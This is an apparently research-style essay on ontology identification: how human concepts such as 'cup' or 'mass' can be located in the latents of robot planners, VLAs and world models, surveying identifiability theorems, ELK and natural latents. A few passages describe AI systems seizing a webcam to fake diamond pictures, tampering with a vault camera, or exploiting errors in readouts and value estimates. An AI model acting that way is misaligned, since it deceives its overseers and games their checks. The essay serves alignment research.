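# Language grounding and ontology identification in hybrid planning systems

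## What ontology identification asks, and where text enters a planning system

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the parts of an AI system's world model that correspond to what people mean by their words. A model's ontology is the set of things it represents. A person's ontology includes cups, drawers and other people, while a trained network's consists of whatever patterns of numbers made its predictions accurate. Anyone who wants to give such a system a goal about cups, or to check whether its plan will break one, has to know which of those patterns represent cups, because the goal or check must be connected to them.

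Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, first posed the ontology identification problem for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The problem now arises in practice because developers build robot controllers and planners from networks that train partly on text and increasingly on video, robot movements and reward. The text gives those networks some language grounding, a dependable link between words and the things they refer to. How much this link helps with the problem depends on where text enters the system and how the rest of training changes the link.

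### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. The goal is to write a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems precise because success can be measured by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example also gives the program unlimited computing power and removes all rival agents to isolate the question of what to count, but two obstacles remain.

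One of them, which Arbital calls "unknown substrate", is that the designers may be wrong about what diamonds are made of. Suppose they know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They label carbon as type 6, write a goal that counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects, and restrict the program to hypotheses in which the universe consists of such atoms. Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and would still want diamonds. The program has no rule for redefining carbon in this way while keeping its goal. Its simplest available hypothesis is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the program's webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in the outer universe that contains this computer, and nobody can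 say how it would behave.

The other obstacle is "unknown representation", where the designers know exactly what diamond is but cannot find it in the program's model. Arbital's example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be generating its sensory input. One of those programs might contain a model of the room accurate to the atom. The designers can interpret its outputs, since these have to match the bits coming from the webcam, but they do not know how it represents atoms. Defining the goal over the outputs does not solve the problem, because an agent that maximises pictures of diamonds does best by taking control of the webcam and showing it pictures.

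In comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the difficulty comes largely from writing the goal by hand. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning to adjust the meaning when its physics changed. This is a good answer to the problem of the unknown substrate, and trained networks don't have hard-coded atoms anyway. It helps much less with the unknown representation, because the designers still have to find where the system's numbers encode the concept it has learned.

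Christiano later worked on that version. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, treated ontology identification as a crucial sub-problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report also uses a diamond as an example, this one kept in a vault. A human's model has one entry for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The AI's model might instead have an entry for every position in space, recording what is there. The difficulty in translating between them is knowing which entries to read. After that, it is easy to go through the positions, find the diamond and report the region.

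Any learned model has this problem. A network encodes its input as a latent, an internal vector or set of vectors, and later layers turn the latent into a prediction. If any invertible transformation is applied to the latent and its inverse is built into the next layer, every prediction stays the same, and so does the training loss. Accuracy alone therefore cannot favour the version in which one coordinate means "diamond" over the countless versions in which that information is spread across hundreds of coordinates. In practice the architecture and the training algorithm narrow the choice, but not towards human vocabulary.

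In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that, in the best case, LeJEPA recovers the true variables of the world up to a rotation or reflection. LeJEPA is a training method that pulls together the latents of related views, such as two frames of one video, while holding the overall distribution of latents to a Gaussian. Suppose the true variables are independent and Gaussian, and drift over time by a simple noisy process. Then a network that reaches the minimum of the loss must produce the latent $h(z) = Qz$, where $z$ lists the true variables and $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix. This is a strong result because the latent keeps all the information in $z$ without nonlinear distortion. But $Q$ is unknown, so a single coordinate of the latent may still mix the height of a cup with the brightness of a lamp.

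Another theorem in the same paper shows that if a rotation leaves the cost unchanged, planning in the rotated coordinates gives the same best actions as planning in the true ones. A system can therefore plan perfectly in coordinates that no human can read, so good planning is no evidence that anyone could attach a goal to "the cup".

Separately trained models can learn similar representations, which is somewhat encouraging. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained world models on different viewpoints of the same environment, with no shared weights, and found that an approximately distance-preserving linear map carries one latent space onto the other. Translation between two networks can therefore be simple, but translation into English may still be hard, because both networks could lack a clean representation of a concept such as "fragile" even if their latent spaces matched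 perfectly.

Arbital observes that a realistic system would meet this problem long before it discovered new physics, whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Such changes are ordinary in a neural network, because any further round of training can rearrange the latents.

### What language models have and a latent planner may lack

Efforts to align language models rely on three things that text provides. First, people can state goals in words, which the model understands reasonably well from its training on text. Second, the model does much of its harder reasoning in words, so a person or a second model can read the steps and look for trouble, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Third, researchers keep finding features inside the network that words can describe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a 2026 paper on oversight, cites Burns and colleagues (2022), who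 found, without using labels, linear directions in a language model's activations that track truth-related information. It takes such results as a sign that knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it.

None of the three is a guarantee. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem holds even though their formal setup assumes that one step of the translation is already done, with each question referring directly to a named variable in the environment. Still, a language model gives a human overseer a starting point.

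A planner that scores predicted latents may offer nothing of the kind. The clearest example is V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built to control a robot arm. An encoder turns each camera frame into a grid of 16 × 16 × 1408 numbers, about 360,000 in all. A predictor forecasts what the grid will be after a given sequence of actions. The user supplies a photograph of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into a goal grid $z_g$. The planner then looks for the actions $\hat{a}_{1:T}$ that minimise

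$$\|P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1,$$

the total absolute difference between the predicted grid and the goal grid, starting from the arm's current state $s_k$ and the current grid $z_k$. The search samples many action sequences at random, keeps the ones that land closest, samples again around those, and repeats. The robot executes the first action and the planner starts over.

The goal here is a photograph and contains no words. A photograph of a cup on a shelf also fixes the lighting and everything else in view, and it cannot represent a condition such as "without spilling". Giving instructions this way can also be laborious. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, Assran and colleagues had to supply two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and switch between them on a fixed schedule. The plan is a list of seven-number changes to the gripper's position, orientation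 and opening, and the futures the planner compared are grids of numbers, so there is no written reasoning to inspect.

Whether the latents contain describable features is less settled. The encoder and predictor were trained without text, so nothing in training pushed the latents towards human vocabulary. But Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to a language model and trained the pair to answer questions about video, scoring 84.0 on the PerceptionTest benchmark for this task. Much of what words describe must therefore be recoverable from the latents with extra training. The planner does not use this information. It minimises a distance over the whole grid, which treats the cup and the tablecloth alike.

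### Four kinds of system and their losses

Text can enter training as a target or only as an input. When it is a target, the network has to produce the right words, and errors in those words change the weights. Text that is only an input affects the weights only to the extent that it helps predict something else. For example, if the instruction was "open the drawer" in every demonstration with a drawer in view, the image is enough to predict the action, and the network can reach a low loss while ignoring the sentence.

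| System | What training minimises | Text as a target | Text as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | Error on the next token, error on actions, or both | In the token term, if there is one | The instruction |
| Language-guided planner | Next-token error for the language model; a separate loss for the controller | For the language model only | The instruction, and the subtask if it is in words |
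| Video world model | Error on future frames or future latents | No | An optional prompt |
| World-action model | Error on future observations and actions together | Not in the basic design | The instruction |

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by further training a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, to output actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, represents the policy as a distribution $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$ over a chunk of upcoming actions $A_t$. The observation $o_t$ contains camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint positions. The basic training method is behaviour cloning, which collects demonstrations, often from people steering the robot remotely, and adjusts the weights until the demonstrated actions become probable.

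*π0* (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, introduced an architecture that many later VLAs share. Its backbone, the pretrained part that encodes images and text, is a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters called PaliGemma. A separate set of 300 million weights, the action expert, attends to the backbone's activations and produces 50 future actions at a time. The expert learns by flow matching. Each training step takes a demonstrated chunk $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$, blends them into $A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and has the expert predict the direction $u$ that leads from the noise to the demonstrated actions. The loss is the squared error,

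$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - u\|^2,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the expert's prediction. To act, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted directions in ten small steps. The instruction sits inside $o$, so in this loss text is purely an input.

Its successor, *π0.5* (2025), is trained partly to predict text. It minimises a cross-entropy term, which penalises wrong next-token predictions, plus $\alpha$ times the flow-matching error. The tokens include image captions, answers to questions about images, and short written subtasks such as "pick up the plate". They also include robot actions in a compressed discrete code, so a large token loss does not necessarily mean a large amount of text. The developers set $\alpha$ to 0 for the first 280,000 training steps and to 10 for another 80,000. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) puts the adjustable weight on the token term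 instead, so setting it to zero leaves only action training, with no text targets.

Which weights each loss term can change matters as much as the term's size. In *π*0.6* (2025), a stop-gradient prevents the action expert's flow-matching error from changing the rest of the model, so the backbone learns only from tokens. This helps ontology identification by protecting the connection between words and latents. The drawback is that the expert still learns to use that connection only as far as doing so lowers the action error.

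A language-guided planner divides the labour between models. A language model chooses or ranks steps, and other learned modules predict their results or carry them out. Kadam and Parsa write the hierarchical version as a product,

$$\pi_{\text{high}}(z_t \mid I_{0:t}, \ell_t)\;\pi_{\text{low}}(A_t \mid I_t, q_t, z_t).$$

The high-level model takes the images $I$ and the instruction $\ell$ and outputs an intermediate $z_t$. The controller then uses $z_t$, the current image and the joint positions $q_t$ to produce actions. *π0* uses such an arrangement for some tasks, with a vision-language model breaking "bus the table" into steps like "pick up the napkin". *π0* compares this to SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model ranks a robot's available skills.

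The language model learned to predict text, while the controller learned from demonstrations or reward, each with its own loss. When the two are trained separately, how the controller responds to "napkin" depends on its own data and initialisation, however well the language model uses the word. In some of the systems in Kadam and Parsa's survey, the controller receives a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal instead of text, so the words don't reach the controller. *π0.5* puts both levels in one network, which writes the subtask and then predicts actions from only the observation and that subtask.

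Video world models are built to predict observations. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines an interactive video world model as one that draws the next observation from $p(o_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{H}_t, a_t, c_t)$, where $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ is the latest action, and $c_t$ is an additional condition that may be text, an image or an edit. Many such models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from frames, so the loss measures error in the picture. A text prompt can change the weather or add an object, but the model never has to output text.

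Other world models predict latents rather than pixels. V-JEPA 2, the encoder used by the robot planner described above, learned from over a million hours of video by predicting the features of masked patches. Its loss is the absolute difference between those predictions and the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for the same patches. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the action-conditioned predictor on under 62 hours of robot video. The predictor's loss has one term for predicting a single step ahead and another for predicting two steps by feeding the first prediction back in. The loss in both stages has no text term.

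Designers have added language at different points to let such planners take instructions. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains a small extra module that turns a sentence and the current latent into a goal latent. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), a single predictor learns both to forecast the effects of actions and to propose intermediate goals from an instruction, so language helps shape the dynamics model itself. *Grounded World Model* (2026) builds its predictor in the latent space of a network already trained to match videos with descriptions, and then needs no language labels. The three systems differ in how far text has reached into the predictive model, but a user typing an instruction would not see the difference.

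A world-action model (WAM) is a robot policy, usually built on a video generator, that learns to predict future observations and actions together. Kadam and Parsa write its target as $p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)$, where $O$ is the next $k$ frames or their latents. In older designs, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the policy was a small separate network that read the world model's latent, so the prediction loss never shaped the policy's own weights. In a joint WAM, one shared backbone feeds both the frame output and the action output, so the prediction loss also shapes the weights that produce actions. Some variants don't generate frames when the robot runs. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) therefore counts a policy as a WAM even if it has no separate world model at run time, as long as observation prediction and action remain coupled.

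According to Kadam and Parsa, the developers of a system called UniWAM argue that a VLA inherits language and object meaning from image–text data but learns physics only through robot actions. A WAM, they argue, inherits knowledge of how scenes change but has not learned to follow or reason about language. If they are right, human concepts should be easier to find in a VLA's backbone than in a WAM's, and the WAM is the more informative case.

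### Four tests

Four questions determine whether text training has made a human concept usable in one of these systems, and a system that passes one can still fail the next.

The simplest tool for testing whether a concept can be found in a latent is a probe, a small predictor that reads a chosen variable from the latent. To test for the concept "the gripper is holding the cup", we freeze the network, record its latent $h$ on a thousand frames, label each frame by hand, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the cup is held. If the formula also works on new frames, the latent contains information about whether the cup is held. Assran and colleagues used a larger, four-layer probe on the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, which classified actions in short clips from the Something-Something v2 dataset with 77.3% accuracy. A probe of that size can do a fair amount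 of computation itself, so a high score does not show that the latent represents the concept in a simple form. Even a small probe may detect the wrong variable, such as height if held cups were always higher than the others in the labelled frames.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each latent as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set:

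$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Its training loss typically combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the activity of the features $f_i$. Suppose one feature is active on frames with an open drawer and zero on nearly all others. A person looking through those frames would label it "open drawer". The label is inferred from examples and can be wrong in borderline cases, such as a half-open drawer or an open cupboard. The concept someone needs may also be missing from the features or split among a dozen of them.

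Neither of those tools can show whether the concept drives behaviour, because a network may encode a fact and never use it. Activation patching tests this by changing the network's activations and observing what the robot does. For example, an experimenter places a red cup and a blue cup in front of the robot, runs the policy with an instruction to pick up the blue one, and saves the activations of one layer. The experimenter then runs the policy again with an instruction to pick up the red cup, but overwrites that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the arm now goes to the blue cup, the saved activations were enough to change the choice. If it still goes to the red cup, the choice may depend on some other layer, or the policy may not be using the words. A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because a whole layer encodes much more than the colour of a cup, and the network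 may never produce the overwritten state by itself.

*Does it persist as non-text training grows?* The non-text share is growing fast. Kadam and Parsa report that robot pretraining data went from about 130,000 episodes for RT-1 in 2022 to about 10,000 hours for *π0* and 20,000 hours for LingBot-VLA in 2026, and that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 added 20,000 hours of video filmed from a human point of view. The test is to repeat the probing and patching on successive versions of a model. Given the rotation result above, the probe has to be refitted each time, because an old probe can fail on a new version when the coordinates have rotated but the concept is intact. That failure still matters to anyone whose safety check relies on the old probe, but it is different from losing the concept, and refitting fixes it.

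A readout that is accurate on ordinary futures can fail when a planner optimises for it. Suppose a readout of "the cup is intact" is right about 99% of ordinary futures, and a planner picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidate plans. If the candidates resemble ordinary futures, the readout misjudges about a hundred of them, and a plan that leaves the cup broken can win with a perfect score. Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chosen plan keeps the cup intact. The vault in the report by Christiano and colleagues is a severe case. The planner there searches for actions after which the predicted camera picture looks good to people, and tampering with the camera can produce an excellent picture. A readout trained on human labels may have learned to report what the model represents, or only what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree on every example that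 people label correctly.

A VLA trained only on demonstrations runs no such search, but training from reward has a similar effect. For *π*0.6*, as Kadam and Parsa describe it, the developers trained a value function and then a policy conditioned on how much better than expected each action turned out. Further training can exploit any error in that value estimate, so the question also applies to VLAs that learn from their own attempts.

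## What text supervision can and cannot fix in a latent representation

Training a model only to predict leaves the coordinates of its latent representation undetermined. Text narrows the choice, because the latent of an image must also agree with the words people attach to it. Identifiability theory describes how much the choice narrows. A factor of the world, such as an object's shape, is identifiable if every network that reaches the lowest possible training loss must encode it in the same way, apart from some stated kind of change. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that when a nonlinear process turns factors into observations, the observations alone cannot identify the factors without further assumptions. Captions are one way to supply the missing information.

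### What captions identify

Contrastive learning, made popular by the model CLIP, is the best-known method for learning from image–text pairs. One encoder turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the caption. Training pulls the two vectors of a true pair together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) proves what this training recovers in the ideal case. It builds on *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), whose theorems cover pairs made by altering a single image, such as by cropping it.

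Daunhawer's model of the data divides the factors behind an image-caption pair into four groups. Content $c$ is identical in the image and the caption. Style $s$ is related but can change, as when a caption calls an olive object brown. The image also has private factors $m_1$, such as an object's angle, which no caption describes, and the caption has private factors $m_2$, such as its phrasing. The image is $x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1)$ and the caption is $x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde{s}, m_2)$, where $\tilde{s}$ is the possibly changed style.

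The theorem makes strong assumptions about these ingredients. Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ must be smooth and invertible, so an image has to contain enough information to recover every factor behind it. All factors are continuous, and nearly every combination of values must be possible. Each style factor has some chance of changing between image and caption, and the private factors are independent of everything else. The designer must also know how many content factors there are, and give each encoder that many outputs. Training then minimises

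$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2)\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(g_1(x_1)) + H(g_2(x_2))\big],$$

which approximates the usual contrastive loss when there are very many mismatched pairs. The encoders $g_1$ and $g_2$ output numbers between 0 and 1, and the entropy $H$ is highest when the outputs are spread evenly. Under these assumptions, any encoders that reach the minimum satisfy $g_i(x_i) = h_i(c)$ for some invertible function $h_i$. The latent contains all of the content and nothing else, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call block-identifiability.

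Private factors drop out because encoding them prevents perfect matching. An encoder that depends only on $c$ can match every true pair exactly and still spread its outputs evenly, so the lowest possible loss requires perfect matching. If the image encoder's output also varied with the object's rotation, which captions never mention, two images that differ only in rotation could have the same caption but different vectors. The caption has only one vector, which cannot equal both, so the loss would rise. The entropy term, in contrast, penalises an encoder that discards part of the content.

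Neither term of the loss refers to individual factors, though. Both encoders can rearrange their outputs in the same way while keeping every pair matched and the outputs evenly spread. Shape and position may therefore come out blended, and further training on the same loss will not separate them.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested this on rendered scenes with 11 known factors. The captions always gave the object's shape and rough position, and named its colour from a palette that varied. Shape and position were easy to predict from the image latent unless it had fewer than three or four dimensions. Rotation, spotlight position and background colour were mostly absent from the latent, whatever its size. The theorem would also exclude the captions' phrasing, but phrasing could still be predicted with 48–80% accuracy, probably because it is discrete and breaks the theorem's continuity assumption.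 Real captions may have the same problem, since they consist entirely of discrete words.

The choice of pairs determines which properties the latent retains. In similar scenes, von Kügelgen and colleagues could hardly predict an object's hue from the latent when the pairs differed by colour distortion ($R^2 = 0.10$, where 1 is perfect), but could predict it well when they differed by large crops ($R^2 = 0.87$). A caption is like a severe alteration of the image, because it keeps a few nameable properties and drops the rest.

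Real captions also contain errors. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to captions that omit some properties and get others wrong at random. At the minimum of the loss, the latent depends only on the properties that captions consistently state correctly. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the new captions omit the same properties. The guarantee is also weaker than the earlier one, since two quite different scenes may share a latent even when nearby scenes do not.

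A latent can seem to encode properties that the captions omit. When Cai and colleagues generated factors independently, a predictor failed to recover the omitted ones ($R^2$ near 0). When the factors were correlated, it could partly infer the omitted ones from those the captions mentioned. So a probe for weight might succeed on a CLIP-like latent only because the latent distinguishes bowling balls from balloons.

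### Hue and mass

A robot's latent has to hold more than captions mention, since it also has to support prediction or control. One theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues comes closer to this case because it covers an encoder that keeps all the information in the image while the training loss compares only some of its coordinates. Those coordinates still isolate the shared factors, and the others can take any form that keeps the whole encoding invertible.

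Take a scene with one box, and a latent $z = (u, m)$ that holds the box's hue $u$ and its mass $m$. Real hue is circular and would need at least two coordinates, but one is enough here. Captions mention the hue and never the mass. The text loss compares the first coordinate with the caption's encoding $t$ of the hue:

$$L_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\,(u - t)^2.$$

Now replace the latent with

$$z' = (u,\; m + u^2).$$

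The first coordinate is unchanged, so the text loss is the same for every image. Predictions of how far the box will slide when pushed also stay the same, because a later layer can subtract the square of the first coordinate from the second to recover $m$. Any other function of hue would work in place of the square.

The change matters to anyone interpreting the latent. For a box of mass 2, the second coordinate is 2 when the hue is 0 and 3 when the hue is 1. Someone who labelled this coordinate "mass" after looking only at boxes of hue 0 would conclude that repainting this box from hue 0 to hue 1 makes it 50% heavier. A planner set to keep the coordinate low, so that the robot lifts only light boxes, would select boxes by colour as well as weight.

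Probes can miss it too. Suppose hue and mass are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The second coordinate then has a variance of 3, with 1 from mass and 2 from squared hue. A linear probe can't cancel the squared term, because $u$ is uncorrelated with $u^2$, so the probe explains only a third of the variance in mass. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to subtract squared hue and explain nearly all of it. The latent contains the mass in both cases, but a person looking for a simple "mass" direction would find a poor one.

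The example favors text supervision in one respect, because its text loss predicts hue from a single coordinate. Many models instead pass the whole latent through a deep language model before predicting a word. Such a model could predict hue equally well from $(u + m^2,\, m)$ by subtracting the squared mass. No single coordinate would then represent hue, even though every caption names it. A low text loss shows that the words can be computed from the latent, but a deeper text decoder allows that computation to be more complex.

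### What would remove the freedom

The simplest remedy is to mention mass in the captions. A force sensor would also work, because the theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues does not require one of the paired signals to be language. If the robot lifted each box and the training loss paired a second coordinate with the sensor's reading, mass would be the shared factor for that coordinate and $m + u^2$ would no longer match. However, a still photograph doesn't determine the weight of a closed box, so the assumption that observations reveal every factor fails. The encoder would need video of the box moving, or other evidence of its weight.

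Another approach restricts the form of the latent. LeJEPA, the training method described earlier that recovers the true factors up to a rotation, excludes the squared term because its loss is lower for latents that stay similar across frames. Klindt and colleagues show that, in their Gaussian world, if each factor has a correlation of $\rho$ between one frame and the next, a purely quadratic function of the factors has a correlation of only $\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.9$, mass alone has a correlation of 0.9, while $m + u^2$, rescaled to unit variance, has a correlation of $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.81) = 0.84$ and therefore a higher loss.

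Text is more useful for resolving the remaining ambiguity, the rotation. In a world with only two factors, hue and mass, captions that fix the direction encoding hue also fix the direction encoding mass, because the two must be at right angles and only one such direction exists. If captions name only three of ten factors, any rotation can still mix the other seven. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent factors and steady, additive noise, the guarantee holds only if the factors are Gaussian. The weights of objects in a kitchen are unlikely to be Gaussian. *DSReg*, a method published in October 2026, is intended to achieve the stronger result of recovering each factor separately, up to order and sign.

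Robots can also act on the world, and Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) proved in *I Act Therefore I Am* that actions can remove the mixing entirely. If there are $d$ factors, and at least $2d + 1$ actions change how they evolve in sufficiently different ways, then each coordinate of the latent depends on exactly one factor. In simulations, the correlation between the coordinates and their matched true factors rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. Liu and colleagues also showed that a latent can decode well even when its coordinates don't match the individual factors. In a simulated control task, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.989$) from the latent of an existing world model called PLDM, but the latent's coordinates matched the individual factors with a score of only 0.485.

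This theorem requires actions that change how each factor itself evolves. Pushing the box does not meet that condition, because it changes the box's velocity but not its mass or hue. Filling the box with sand would change its mass, and painting it would change its hue. Ordinary robot data contains few such actions, so a model trained on pushes and the resulting motion may encode mass in its latent without giving it a separate coordinate. *Do-JEPA* (2026) also starts from the premise that interventions can identify causes where observation cannot, but it does not try to recover the causal variables from pixels.

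Even if the latent coordinates were perfectly separated, they would be unlabelled. Someone would still have to identify which one represents mass, though weighing a few boxes would be enough to do that.

### The case that human concepts appear anyway

The theorems so far describe what a loss guarantees, but trained networks may do better, because the world may favour some concepts over others. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts if they learn about the same environment. Its defenders point out that small children learn new words from a handful of examples. That is too little information to pick out one concept from all the possible ones, so the child must already have had a short list of candidate concepts.

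Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave part of this idea a mathematical form. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

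The left-hand condition, mediation, requires $\Lambda$ to account for everything the two observations have in common. The right-hand condition, redundancy, requires that either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Two distant portions of the gas give the same temperature, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

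If Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is natural, then it is a function of any variable Bob uses that also mediates between the observations. Bob's variable must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, including $\Lambda$. Conversely, Alice can be certain of a translation only if $\Lambda$ can be worked out from each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone, since Bob could use either one as his hidden variable. Both results still hold approximately when there are small errors. In an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the majority result of one batch can be worked out from the other to within about 0.06 bits on average. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

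Whether mass is a natural latent depends on the observations. It isn't one for two photographs of a closed box, because neither photograph reveals the mass. But if $X_1$ is how far the box slides after a standard push and $X_2$ is how deeply it dents a cushion, either one gives the mass. The mass also explains why the two are correlated, so the conditions for a natural latent roughly hold. A robot that handles boxes could therefore have a natural concept of mass that a model trained on captioned photographs lacks.

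The theorem allows the awkward latent. If Bob uses $(u,\, m + u^2)$, mass is still a function of Bob's latent. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may be complicated, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have the hard work of matching words to latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so they suggest that a network with limited capacity should tend to represent it directly. This is an informal expectation, which they don't prove. The argument is also weaker once the network must store hue for other reasons, because $(u, m)$ and $(u,\, m + u^2)$ both take two numbers to store.

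### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known empirical version of the convergence idea is the platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. If so, text would give good access to the latents of a network that was never trained on text.

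The main test used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, a vision model picked out the ten most similar other images, and a language model picked out the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The alignment score was the share of items that appeared on both lists, and it was higher for better language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lists later evidence for this, including a 2025 method that matches images to text without any known pairs and a 2026 finding that a rotation or reflection maps one independently trained image–text model onto another. The matching method is more surprising because it works between unrelated models, but the tests used small collections such as CIFAR-100.

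*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the original evidence for the hypothesis was an artifact of how similarity was measured. Many similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when their latents are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. The paper corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which items were matched across networks and checking how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

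Koepke and colleagues then showed that the remaining agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which is a loose standard for similarity. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items but still compared ten neighbours, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score between vision and language held steady when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection.

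Koepke and colleagues use a photograph of a car as an illustration. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible, but the difference matters for a robot because reaching for a door handle depends on the car's pose. Longer descriptions helped only up to 100–250 words. The trend with stronger language models also flattened for recent models when Koepke and colleagues measured strength by tests of knowledge and reasoning.

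The dispute isn't quite settled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of neighbourhood and of overall geometry differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that the agreement between vision and language models depends on the image, and that selecting images can raise or lower it. On present evidence, the representations of separately trained networks match much better on whether a scene contains a cup than on the cup's details. This match is therefore more useful for finding "cup" in a latent representation than for finding "tilted just enough to spill".

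### The case that a strong predictor may use other concepts

Wentworth has described the natural abstraction hypothesis as his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning advanced AI is extremely difficult. On the pessimistic view, human concepts may have no faithful and robust translation into a powerful system's model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that models everything directly as quantum fields. The model includes people, since it simulates the matter they consist of, but the AI doesn't use the concepts "person" or "company" in its reasoning. To give it a goal about a company, one would need to specify the company in terms of quantum fields.

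Such an AI could learn what people mean well enough to predict how a person would answer "Is this part of the company?" in any case, and it could act on those predictions. But its goal would then be tied to a predicted answer. During training, a real person gives the answers, and many internal quantities match them, such as the person's judgement, the sound waves in one part of a room, or the contents of a computer's memory. These quantities stop matching one another when the person leaves the room or the computer is reused. The AI still predicts the physical world perfectly, so no error reveals that it has been tracking the wrong quantity.

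Critics reply that this is the familiar problem of generalising beyond the training data, which can arise without strange concepts. They have a point, since a system with entirely human concepts could also learn to track the sound waves instead of the person's judgement. But strange concepts make the problem worse, because they remove the reason to expect the person's judgement to be the simplest quantity to learn. Another reply is that someone could always be present to check, but this seems impractical for a robot that compares thousands of imagined futures before each movement. Wentworth offered the quantum example as an extreme illustration and does not expect a real AI to work this way.

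*Constituting What Counts* takes a position between the two. It accepts that human and machine pictures of the world do not align automatically, and proposes an interface in which people define the lasting objects and machines infer the events that happen to them. With a robot, people would define what counts as the cup, and the system would infer when it falls. The system would still need to keep its latent representation correctly linked to the cup.

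### Which premises can be tested

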